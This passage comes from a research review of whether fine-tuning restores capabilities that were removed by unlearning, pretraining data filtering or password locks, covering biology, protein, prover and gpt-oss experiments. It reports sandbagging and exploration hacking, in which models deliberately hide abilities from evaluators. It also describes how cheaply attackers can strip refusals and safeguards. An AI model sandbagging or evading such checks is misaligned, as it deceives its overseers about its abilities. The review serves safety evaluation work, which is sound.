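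Cha and colleagues (2025) introduced LoKU, and Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced Obliviate, in papers whose titles claimed robustness. In this independent test, LoKU, combined with an add-on called FILA, destroyed Llama-3.1-8B's general abilities, and Obliviate left the model's hazardous knowledge in place. These results may partly reflect tuning, because Ataee and Triantafillou chose the settings themselves, and a method's inventors might get better results from it. Ataee and Triantafillou also tried adding random noise during unlearning, which others had proposed to make it more robust, but this did not materially change the main patterns.

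*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui and colleagues, 2026) proposes another way to resist tampering, which is to constrain the weights during unlearning. The comparison of twelve methods did not include it, so it provides no evidence for or against this approach. Meanwhile, attacks have come to require less compute. Ataee and Triantafillou cite work by Bakman and colleagues (2026) in which a single step of fine-tuning brought forgotten knowledge back.

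The evidence is weaker for larger models. On Qwen3-32B, the biggest of the four, ten of the twelve methods left biology accuracy slightly above its original 81.5%, and one other broke the model. Relearning after those ten methods recovered almost nothing because almost nothing was missing. Each result also comes from one modest fine-tuning budget, and Ataee and Triantafillou expect that a stronger attack would recover more from every model. Their results therefore sit near the low-budget end of the fine-tunability curve. They show that the working models had kept the knowledge, but not that a collapsed model would stay collapsed under a stronger attack.

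As of late 2026, strong evidence shows that fine-tuning quickly restores unlearned knowledge in models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. No method in this comparison both removed the knowledge durably and left a usable model. Such a method may exist, but a developer should see it withstand other people's attacks before relying on it for an open-weight release.

### What a restored score leaves unmeasured

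Most of these results show recovered multiple-choice accuracy, and choosing an answer from four is easier than producing it. When Hu and colleagues tried to reverse RMU unlearning in a model, it regained its ability to pick the right option, but they could not get it to complete sentences on the same material. Their 70 questions without answer choices are closer to what a person seeking help would ask, though each still calls for one short answer.

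WMDP's biology section includes some practical knowledge, such as how to troubleshoot a laboratory experiment. But picking the most likely fault from a list is only a small part of troubleshooting, which also requires noticing that a result is wrong and changing the plan when the first fix fails.

These experiments also never gave a model a long task, whether before unlearning, after unlearning, or after relearning. Relearning returned the models roughly to their original scores, but nobody had measured what the original models could do with the knowledge over many steps. A model the size of Zephyr-7B may never have had the long-horizon skill that would make its knowledge dangerous. If so, there was no such skill for unlearning to hide or relearning to restore.

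## Hazardous knowledge that was filtered out before training

Unlearning is applied to a model that has already learned the hazardous material. A developer can instead remove the material from the pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well this filtering withstands fine-tuning. Their experiment deals with missing knowledge, since the training history shows what the models were never trained on.

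### Models that never saw the documents

O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments) per model. The models shared one design but differed in whether their training data included text on dual-use biology, which has uses in both medicine and weapons. Commercial developers also filter their data, as OpenAI did for its gpt-oss models, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.

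The filter has two stages. The first checks documents for blocked terms, which a language model extracted from the 24,453 documents on hazardous biology that accompany WMDP. Documents without enough of these terms, about 92% of the total, go straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier uses context to classify whether each flagged document concerns hazardous biology. This stage is meant to restore harmless documents, such as a museum's page on the history of plague that might contain several blocked terms. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

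Filtering for both models relied mostly on the keyword stage. For the first 500 billion tokens, O'Brien and colleagues dropped every flagged document, including harmless ones. The last 50 billion tokens were higher-quality text. The "strong" version again dropped every flagged document, which removed 9.4% of the documents in this portion, while the "weak" version used the classifier and removed 5%. The filtering did little harm to the models' scores on tests of general knowledge.

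### Questions that reward guessing

WMDP had to be revised before it could show that a model lacked a fact. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. They stopped training their unfiltered model when it scored about 50%, so a model could come within a few points of it using answer length alone, without knowing any biology. Correcting for random guessing would still leave the longest-answer strategy with a score of 28%.

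They made two stricter sets of questions. For the first, they showed three other language models the answer choices without the question and dropped the questions these models could still answer, which left 868 of the original 1,273. In the second, which has 1,076 questions, the tested model never sees the choices side by side. The scorer measures how probable the model finds each answer on its own, adjusts for length, and takes the most probable. The filtered models scored at about chance on this second set.

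### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on the same 24,453 documents. The two passes through the documents totaled 305 million tokens and took about 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights). The researchers report that the filtered models remained resistant throughout. In earlier work, safeguards added after pretraining had failed within a few hundred steps or fewer, so they describe the improvement as more than tenfold.

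Scores may have risen during fine-tuning even where the filtered models "resisted" it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes the same result as the amount of fine-tuning needed to recover the lost performance. Ten thousand steps is probably closer to the point where the protection runs out than to an amount it easily withstands.

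A second test distinguishes missing knowledge from latent knowledge more clearly. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. Like RMU, this method scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text. They then fine-tuned both this model and the filtered models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change. The articles couldn't supply specialist facts that the filtered models had never learned, so fine-tuning on them could restore only knowledge that a model already had.

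This comparison holds the type of ability constant. The models were the same size, had mostly the same training data and answered the same questions, so the main difference was whether the weights held the facts. Fine-tuning restored latent knowledge faster than it taught missing knowledge. If facts were easy to restore simply because they are facts, the filtered models should have learned them quickly from documents on the tested subjects. Łucki and colleagues needed only ten harmless passages to restore most of what RMU had hidden in a model of similar size. The filtered models may have learned slowly partly because two passes through the documents gave them few chances to see each fact.

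Even on the stricter question sets, scores may rise without the model gaining knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also trained some filtered models on documents full of false biology, hoping to make the real facts harder to learn later. This brought no clear benefit over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores, even though false documents can't teach correct answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that training on text that resembled real biology helped the models exploit cues in the questions. If so, the same effect may explain some of the recovery seen after fine-tuning on real documents.

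Missing knowledge returns more slowly than unlearned knowledge, but the size of the difference is less certain. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters without medical text, a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They then measured how much fine-tuning each model needed to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. A model filtered by dropping whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did, needed only 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens as a model unlearned with RMU, while one filtered by removing individual medical tokens needed 13 times as many.

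Two things help explain the smaller figure. First, Rathi and Radford measured what full recovery required. The unlearned model made up much of its loss almost immediately, while the filtered models improved gradually, so a test that stopped early would have shown a larger gap. Second, dropping documents on a subject can leave fragments of it in the remaining data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from short phrases in English pages. Similarly, a filter that leaves fragments of medicine in the data may leave a model with partial medical knowledge.

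The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also weaker than other open models of their size, and O'Brien and colleagues did not train them to follow instructions. They could answer single questions but not act as assistants or agents. The experiment therefore fills in the table's cell for missing knowledge but provides no direct evidence about long tasks.

### The cost of computing and the cost of data

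Restoring missing knowledge may be slow but still cheap. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one fine-tuning run of the kind O'Brien and colleagues used takes about ten hours on a single high-end chip (GPU) and costs less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and expertise to run thousands more.

O'Brien and colleagues instead base their case for filtering on the difficulty of collecting data. An attacker needs text containing the missing facts to restore them, but not to recover knowledge still latent in the model. The WMDP texts and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and they estimate that collecting good fine-tuning data could take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert effort. Truly dangerous material could be harder to collect than WMDP's proxy texts because the collector would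 need to know what belongs in it.

The argument is plausible, but the $200,000 is weak support for it because that sum also paid for the test questions, which an attacker doesn't need. Nobody has established how good the data must be, either. O'Brien and colleagues say the relationship between the effort spent on a dataset and its effect in fine-tuning is poorly understood, so a careless collection might work nearly as well as a careful one.

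Data can also cost far more to create than to obtain. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black estimate that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million to train, while the data behind it cost about $12 billion and took decades of laboratory work. Anyone can now download that data for free. Data is a bottleneck only while its holders restrict access, which is why the three want controls on new datasets about dangerous pathogens. They think data may be a strong bottleneck but say that real uncertainty remains.

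### Evo 2 and the fifty-step result

An experiment on a different kind of model seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*. Evo 2 is an open-weight model that predicts the letters of DNA much as a language model predicts words. For safety, its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes plants, animals and people. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of tests called BioRiskEval and reported that fine-tuning could restore some of the excluded ability within 50 steps, compared with the 10,000 in *Deep Ignorance*.

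The figure is accurate, but it comes from one narrow test. Wei and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of options a model is choosing between at each position. DNA has four letters, so random guessing gives a perplexity of 4 and perfect prediction gives 1. They fine-tuned Evo 2 on every species in a genus except one, then measured its perplexity on the remaining species. Within 50 fine-tuning steps, perplexity fell to the level of harmless DNA from Evo 2's original training data. Species in one genus tend to have similar genomes, so the fine-tuning data already contained much of what the model had to predict. Wei and colleagues call the result unsurprising.

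Their other tests gave slower or weaker results.

| Test | Fine-tuning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the DNA of a left-out species (two cases) | 50 steps | Perplexity as low as on harmless DNA |
| Predict the DNA of a left-out genus (first case) | 1,000 steps | Perplexity about 20% lower, but still above harmless DNA |
| Predict the DNA of a left-out genus (second case) | 2,000 steps | No significant change |
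| Rank the effects of mutations in human viruses | 2,000 steps | Correlation with laboratory results up from 0.034 to 0.164 |

The last row is the closest to what a misuser might want. Its correlation of 0.164 is weak, since a perfect ranking would score 1, but it approached the score of ESM-2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses. The gap between the two models was small before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning closed most of it.

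Steps are also a poor unit for comparing the two studies, because the amount of data processed per step can vary widely. The 50 steps took 0.72 GPU-hours, and Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the full run in *Deep Ignorance* took about ten. By that estimate, the gap is about 14-fold in GPU-hours, compared with 200-fold in steps, on models of nearly the same size. The mutation result took 28.9 GPU-hours, roughly three times the estimate for the full *Deep Ignorance* run.

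Some of what Evo 2 seemed to regain may never have been missing. Without any fine-tuning, Wei and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the model's internal activations, and the formula's mutation rankings reached a correlation of 0.159. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes this as harmful knowledge that may persist in the hidden layers. "Persist" is slightly misleading, because the developers had left those genomes out of the training data. Filtering removed only one part of a subject that Evo 2 otherwise knew well, and the model more likely learned general regularities from other organisms. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* reports that the training data ranged from bacteria, and the viruses that infect them, to plants and people.

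A second study of Evo 2 found less recovery, and the fine-tuned model had mostly learned the particular genomes in its fine-tuning data. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect people. Median perplexity on those genomes fell from 3.84 to 2.16, but on 12 held-out genomes it fell only from 3.83 to 3.55. A control version, fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria, which were already in Evo 2's training data, reached 3.73 on the same 12 genomes, and the difference was not statistically significant. On a separate task involving mutations in a virus that neither version had been trained on, the fine-tuned model scored 0.59, where chance is 0.5 and a specialised tool scores 0.8.

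Neither study could compare Evo 2 with an otherwise identical model trained on the excluded viruses, so neither could show what full recovery would look like. Maiwald and colleagues made that comparison for protein models, training models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, and the drop in performance was greater for larger models. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins then brought average performance back to the level of the unfiltered model at every size. Even the largest model needed less than $80 of computing and at most about 1.4 billion tokens, 0.4% of the number used in its pretraining.

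The studies therefore conflict less than their step counts suggest. Restoring filtered language models and filtered protein models both seem to cost some tens of dollars once someone has the right data. The main difference is that the protein data is easier to get, because most of the relevant sequences are public. In both cases, the fine-tuning data had to cover the missing subject closely. The Evo 2 results fit this pattern, since training on one genus helped little with another.

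It isn't clear how this changes for larger models. Maiwald and colleagues found that bigger models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens to recover, while Rathi and Radford found that they needed a smaller share. Neither team trained a model anywhere near the size of today's leading open-weight models.

### Supplying missing facts in the prompt

An attacker may not need to put the missing facts into a filtered model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. A non-specialist would struggle with each question alone but find it trivial with the abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, so connecting such a model to a search tool would supply many of the missing facts without fine-tuning.

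Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it worse at using an abstract in the prompt, but no defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested held up against fine-tuning combined with the abstracts. They point out that a person who can search for the facts gains little from a model that only repeats them. That is true of single questions, but it is less reassuring if the model can also work out what to do with the facts over many steps. The models they tested were too limited to show this ability.

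It is an open question whether someone could supply a missing skill in the same way. A fact fits in a prompt, and the model only has to find it and use it. A procedure fits too, and a checklist for closing a firm's yearly accounts would help a model that had been failing because it didn't know which totals to compare. But no checklist can list every mistake the model will make. The model still has to notice that a figure looks wrong, trace it to an entry thirty steps earlier and redo everything that depended on it. Written instructions can probably supply the knowledge of what to do, but they may help much less with repairing errors. An experiment could test this by giving increasingly detailed instructions to a model that fails long tasks and measuring how much further it gets.

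Another system could also supply the skill. Righetti and colleagues describe a case in which a commercial coding agent did specialised biological computing for an AI engineer with no background in biology. Because the agent has the skill, whoever controls access to the agent can still restrict its use, unless the agent is itself an open-weight model.

### Knowledge, propensities and skills

Filtering works better on some kinds of content than on others. Maini and colleagues (2025) and Li and colleagues (2025, a different team from the one behind WMDP) both filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text from training data. They found that the resulting models, after safety training, were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from Maini's group and found that the filtered versions were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning.

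O'Brien and colleagues speculate that the difference comes from the distinction between knowledge and propensities, which are tendencies close to willingness, such as producing toxic text or trying to comply with harmful requests. Scientific facts are precise and each appears in only a few documents, so filtering out those documents can remove the fact. Because propensities require no precise information, removing any particular set of documents may not prevent them, and a model may even need some exposure to bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. This explanation fits the results so far.

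A model can still learn to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered out of its training data, but this depends on how the developer filters. Rathi and Radford tested this with medicine. After refusal training, a model trained on data with individual medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. A model trained on data with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

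Long-horizon skill fits neither category neatly. Like knowledge, it is a capability, but it probably doesn't come from a small set of documents on one topic. In programming forums, repair manuals and recipe comments, people describe finding and fixing their mistakes. Rathi and Radford note that text can teach a capability without containing the knowledge that a filter targets. A developer who tried to filter out planning and error repair would have to remove much of what makes the model useful. Filtering by topic would more likely produce a model that lacks the hazardous facts but keeps whatever general skill at long tasks it learned from the rest of its training. If that skill carries over to the hazardous subject, which none of these experiments tested, the developer's protection would depend on how hard the facts are to find.

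## Suppressed skills that return after a few demonstrations

The experiments with unlearned and filtered models compared latent knowledge with missing knowledge. To find out whether skills return slowly because they are skills, researchers need a model that has a skill but doesn't show it. Several teams have built or found such models, and in most cases a few good demonstrations restored the skill about as quickly as relearning restores facts. But these skills involved short tasks, such as writing a program or calling a tool.

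### Models locked behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password. The models learned to imitate good answers when the password was present and the poor answers of a much weaker model when it was absent. A locked coding model therefore writes working programs with the password and mostly broken ones without it.

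The same weights fail without the password and succeed with it, so the ability is in the weights. The score with the password is also a known ceiling, so the experimenter can work out how much of the hidden skill a given amount of fine-tuning without the password has recovered.

Greenblatt's group locked models of about 7 billion parameters on four main tasks: writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining what is wrong with a faulty program, and answering the multiple-choice questions in MMLU. On the first three, which require long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than 4. MMLU needed a few hundred.

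The task closest to a knowledge quiz needed the most examples, the opposite of what one would expect if skills were slower to return than knowledge. But comparing the number of demonstrations isn't quite fair, because an MMLU demonstration is a single letter, while a programming demonstration is a whole program. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that the longer answers carry more information and are harder to memorise. Counted in words of training text, the gap would shrink and might even reverse.

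Recovery was less complete for code critiques, where fine-tuning on reference critiques left the model well below its ceiling. This was probably because the hidden skill came from RL, which had produced better critiques than imitating the reference ones could. When the demonstrations instead came from the strong model whose critiques the locked model had learned to imitate, its score came very close to the ceiling, so the skill was recoverable with demonstrations that matched it better.

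Fine-tuning on answers from Llama-7B, a less capable model, also often left the locked models far below their ceilings, however many answers the training used. This matters for dangerous tasks because someone trying to restore a hidden skill may have no examples of the task done well.

When mathematics was locked, demonstrations from one branch restored performance in the others. In a model locked on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations of one helped restore the other. Demonstrations from subjects that had never been locked were much less effective.

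Such a lock might be easy to remove only because it was added after the model had learned the skill. Greenblatt's group tested this with small models on an artificial task that involved applying a sequence of simple functions to four numbers. Some models learned the task normally and acquired the lock later, while others were trained in the locked state from the start. Those locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock, but the total was still small.

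### Rewards without demonstrations

RL recovered the same skills less reliably than imitation did. When Greenblatt's group used RL without any demonstrations, it recovered most of the hidden performance on programs and critiques. It worked poorly on mathematics when the locked model had learned to imitate Pythia-1B, which solves so few of the problems that RL had few correct answers to reward. When models were locked to produce random text, RL had no successful outputs to reward.

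A skill can therefore be present in the weights and still look missing to someone who tries only RL. This problem is probably worse for long tasks, because a model that underperforms at each step will almost never finish one. If performance on a long task doesn't improve under RL, the experimenter can't tell from that alone whether the model lacks the skill or has it and never displays it.

### Larger models and harder locks

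Password locks are also easy to undo in a larger model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used versions of Llama-3.3-70B, which is about ten times the size of the models above. One team trained some models to sandbag, which means scoring below their true ability on a test, and trained others to behave oddly without losing any ability. A second team tried to tell them apart. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration from the relevant test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model.

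Demonstrations from tests on which the models were not sandbagging did not remove the lock, and neither did training against refusals. By contrast, Łucki and colleagues had restored hidden biology knowledge with passages almost unrelated to the questions. Removing a sandbagging lock seems to require an example of the task on which the model is sandbagging, even if one example is enough.

The single demonstration also sometimes raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging. A quick gain alone is therefore weak evidence of suppression, since the model may just have learned what kind of answer the test expects. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password locks may be easier to undo than sandbagging that arises in other ways, and they used only tests with clear correct answers.

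Some suppressed skills resist ordinary fine-tuning. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, which carry information between words. They looked for heads whose activity became less connected with that of related heads when a model underperformed, then trained small adjustments to those heads alone. In one test, they instructed Mistral-24B to give wrong answers, which held its MMLU score to 24%. Training on four demonstrations raised the score to 71% with their method and 68% with ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights.

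The two methods differed much more on a pair of password-locked Mistral models. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights brought them to only 28% and 18%, while adjusting the selected heads brought both to about 52%. Putting five correct examples in the prompt, without any training, gave 58% and 51%, so the models clearly had the ability and ordinary fine-tuning failed to bring out most of it.

Niyigaba and colleagues used multiple-choice tests, so their results are evidence about hidden knowledge more than hidden skill. The results fit the earlier finding that restoring MMLU performance took a few hundred demonstrations. They also show that hidden abilities do not always return quickly. The speed depends on the method and on how the ability was hidden. Even with the same four demonstrations, results from ordinary fine-tuning sometimes varied widely between runs.

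### A theorem prover that stopped calling tools

Researchers build password locks on purpose, but a skill can also disappear as a side effect of other training. This happened to Goedel-Prover-V2, which writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Its developers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, a general open-weight model, on about 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics.

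The base model was good at calling tools. To call a tool, a model writes a request in a fixed format that another program can carry out. For example, a bakery's model might look up an order by naming the order database and putting the customer's number in the right field. In *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this skill on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which covers tools such as weather services, databases and file systems. The base model scored 89.4%. The version fine-tuned on mathematics scored 4.6%, and a later version that had also gone through RL on Lean problems scored 18.1%.

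Chung's group then fine-tuned the prover on recorded sessions in which a model searches a library of Lean theorems and uses what it finds in a proof. No available model could produce good sessions alone, so the group had Qwen3-32B run the searches and the prover write the final proof. They kept only sessions whose proof passed Lean's check and used a theorem from the search. The table gives the results for the version without RL. The last column covers questions where no available tool is relevant and the model should not call one.

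| Model | Correct tool calls | Correctly makes no call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, the base model | 89.4% | 80.0% |
| After training on formal mathematics | 4.6% | 95.8% |
| After 100 tool-using sessions | 83.8% | 21.7% |
| After 1,000 sessions | 83.5% | 36.3% |
| After 18,000 sessions | 80.2% | 49.2% |

The sessions contained only one tool, a search engine for theorems, so they could not have taught the model to query a weather service or a database. Yet the model could do both afterwards. Most of that skill must have come from elsewhere, and the obvious source is what remained of the base model's training. The same reasoning applies to the ten biology passages that reversed most of RMU's effect.

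Chung and colleagues add that a model learning tool use from scratch should have gained more from 18,000 sessions than from 100, whereas the prover's score levelled off at 100. This is good evidence that the extra variety wasn't needed. However, they repeated the 100 sessions many times, so the total amount of training was roughly comparable in both runs.

Their other argument for suppression is weaker. They blended the prover's weights with the base model's in different proportions and found that some blends mentioned tools well before they could call them properly. But every blend contains some of the base model, so the mentions may come from the base model and be poor evidence of what the prover had kept.

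The transfer may also be slightly less remarkable than it sounds. Chung's group contrast the format of the Lean sessions with that of the general test, which uses JSON, a common way of labelling data for programs. But their published instructions for the Lean sessions also ask for a JSON object, inside a pair of tags. The model had some practice with a format close to the test's, though none with the test's tools.

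Alternatively, the mathematics training might have destroyed the habit of calling tools but left a general ability to read a description and fill in a form. A hundred examples could then have taught the habit again. Ruling this out would require running the same fine-tuning on a comparable model that had never learned to call tools. The difference hardly matters to an attacker, since the skill returns with little training in either case, but it matters for the theory because "latent" may describe the parts of a skill better than the skill as a whole.

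Models specialised in long written reasoning show a similar pattern. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) reports that such models rely on their own reasoning and avoid calling tools, and that supervised fine-tuning gets them to use tools actively.

### What the restored prover could do

The prover regained the ability to call tools much faster than the judgement of when to call them. After 100 sessions it correctly held back on only 21.7% of the questions where no tool was relevant, against 80.0% for the base model. It had scored 95.8% before those sessions because it almost never called tools at all. Chung's group think the score fell because every training session included a useful search, so the model never practised doing without one. Training on about 120,000 sessions raised the score to 67.1%, still below the base model.

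Restored tool use also helped the prover prove theorems. On ProofNet, a set of 186 problems, it solved 48 within 32 attempts each, up from 40. Of those 48 proofs, 36 used a theorem that the prover had never written in any attempt without the search tool. Searching thus supplied facts that the prover didn't produce by itself, much as abstracts in the prompt did for the filtered models. But the gain was modest, and on an easier set of problems the success rate fell from 84.0% to 82.0%.

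### Tasks that agents forget during training

RL can also make a model worse at tasks it used to solve. In *Agentic-OPD*, Bian, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained small models as agents, which act over several turns and see the result of each action. In one run, the model learned to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, and the researchers saved 100 copies of it during training. The last copy solved 2,808 of the test questions, but 4,553 were each solved by at least three of the 100 copies.

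Forgetting explains only part of the difference, because some of the 4,553 were probably lucky hits. Suppose each of a model's 100 saved copies independently has a 5% chance of answering a certain question correctly. At least three copies will then get it right about 88% of the time, even though the model could never answer it reliably. Neighbouring copies are not really independent, so this calculation is only a rough illustration.

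Bian's group recovered part of the loss by using the earlier copies as teachers. They had the copy with the best overall score attempt tasks. Where it failed and an earlier copy did better, they trained it towards the choices the earlier copy would have made. Average scores on the search tests rose by 2.6 to 7.4 percentage points, depending on the model. In one run examined more closely, the model regained the ability to solve 60 of 2,000 questions but lost it for 45 others. At least one earlier copy had solved each of the 60.

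This recovery was slower and less complete than the prover's. Bian and colleagues were trying to improve a model across many tasks at once, whereas the prover had lost one broad habit. The method needs the earlier copies, which an outsider who downloads only the finished model won't have. Because the teachers demonstrate the lost behaviour, the experiment can't show how much of it was still in the weights and how much the model relearned.

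### Tasks that take hours

All of these skills are small compared with a long project. The general test of tool use scores single calls. The longest tasks Bian's group used were household chores in a text-based game, with a limit of 50 turns. In their published example, the agent washes a tomato and puts it on a side table in seven actions. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) come closest to studying a suppressed skill in dangerous agent work. They found that imitating harmless example runs quickly restored suppressed abilities where RL had failed.

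No published study appears to have suppressed a model's competence at tasks that take a person hours and then tried to restore it. The results for short skills make quick recovery plausible but don't establish it, because errors compound over many steps. The prover regained about 94% of the base model's accuracy on single calls. If a task needed ten correct calls in a row and errors were independent, the base model would finish about 33% of the time and the restored prover about 17%. These estimates don't account for the unnecessary calls the restored model would also make.

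The missing experiment could use harmless tasks. Researchers could take a model that reliably finishes software tasks of several hours, lock it so that it performs like a much weaker one, and measure its time horizon again after one, ten and a hundred demonstrations. If the horizon recovered after the first few, that would show that a long-horizon skill can return as readily as a short one when the weights already hold it. If the model instead regained single steps while its horizon stayed short, that would suggest that the ability to notice and repair errors returns separately from the ability to perform the steps, much as the prover regained the ability to call tools but not the judgement of when not to use them.

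## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss in biology and cybersecurity

OpenAI has come closest to testing hazardous knowledge and long tasks side by side. Before releasing its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025, it fine-tuned the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that scores rose substantially on many biology tests but barely changed in cybersecurity. These results don't establish that fine-tuning restored knowledge but not skill, because the two experiments differed in many other ways.

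### The assumed attacker

Developers of open-weight models had mostly estimated misuse by checking how often the released model refuses unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues objected that a determined attacker would alter the model first. They asked how capable a skilled attacker could make gpt-oss, and whether the altered model would be more capable than other models people could already use.

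OpenAI assumes an attacker who knows machine learning well, has strong RL infrastructure, can collect training data in the dangerous field and has a seven-figure dollar budget for compute, but can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. That budget is far larger than in the relearning experiments, where a few harmless passages were often enough to restore hazardous knowledge.

This attacker could probably afford the computing power to train a model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $4.2 million, which is also a seven-figure sum. But the attacker would be short of the data, the expertise and the money for the experiments that precede a successful run.

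The team mostly used RL, with the same training system that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. This brought its refusal rate close to 0% and, with some tuning, didn't harm the model's general abilities. They then trained one version to do well in biology and another in cybersecurity.

Outside scrutiny matters here because OpenAI was testing a model that it wanted to release. METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. For example, it added training data on finding errors in laboratory protocols and a new test of that ability. It did not adopt a recommendation to use stronger scaffolding (the software that organises a model's attempts at a task) in every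 evaluation.

### Biology: refusals and a web browser

For biology, the team trained gpt-oss to use a web browser while answering questions. The training material included several sets of biology questions, such as WMDP's. Early experiments had shown that the model was furthest behind experts at debugging protocols, so the team also made a set of protocols with deliberate errors for it to find.

The table compares the fine-tuned model with people who hold PhDs in relevant fields.

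| Test | Task | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Write answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the expert score |
| Tacit knowledge | Choose answers that usually require hands-on experience or contacts in the field | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Explain how to fix an error in a published protocol | 42% for the median expert, 54% for a higher expert baseline | Below both |
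| TroubleshootingBench | Find an error in an unpublished protocol | 36.4% for a strong individual | Below the expert score |

The released gpt-oss scored about 0% on the long-form questions because it refused to answer them. Fine-tuning raised its score above the experts', the largest rise in the study. Since the original score doesn't indicate how much biology the model already knew, the rise can't show how much it gained.

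The other three tests use harmless questions, which the released model rarely refused. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the overall improvement to refusal removal and the browser, and some to greater ability in biology. A browser supplies facts that needn't be in the weights before or after fine-tuning, as the abstracts did for the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*.

Fine-tuning mostly made gpt-oss willing to give biology answers it could already produce, and better at looking up the rest. "Restored knowledge" is therefore a poor description of the result, because it implies that the model had lost facts and that training put them back or uncovered them. The distinction should matter to developers, even if it doesn't matter to attackers, because unlearning and data filtering affect the knowledge stored in a model's weights but don't stop the model from reading a web page.

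OpenAI had tried to limit what gpt-oss knew by filtering hazardous text out of the pretraining data and cutting several biology datasets roughly in half. To measure the effect of the halving, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model whose biology data had not been halved. After they removed refusals from both, the models scored about the same on both biology and general tests. The halving had apparently removed little of gpt-oss's biology knowledge, so there was little for fine-tuning to restore. This doesn't conflict with the results of O'Brien and colleagues, who dropped every document their filter flagged, because half the usual number of biology papers can still contain most of the facts.

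The team also did not train gpt-oss on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out, which would be the most direct way to supply the missing knowledge. They list this among methods that might have produced further gains, so their biology result could underestimate what an attacker with the right documents could achieve.

Protocol debugging is the part of the biology work that looks most like skill. The fine-tuned model scored below the experts on it despite training data made for the purpose, but o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, also scored below them. This shows that debugging was generally hard for mid-2025 models, and the comparison with experts doesn't show how much the targeted training helped. Each question also requires only one short answer about one error, so the test covers little of what laboratory troubleshooting involves.

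On SecureBio's four tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model that also had a browser. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune DeepSeek's model for the comparison, and they acknowledge that this led them to underestimate the worst case for the other open-weight models.

### Cybersecurity: 264 puzzles and five networks

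For cybersecurity, the team trained gpt-oss on 264 CTF challenges from high-school, college and unclassified sets. The model worked in a terminal with common security tools and could browse the web, except for sites that contained solutions. The team kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

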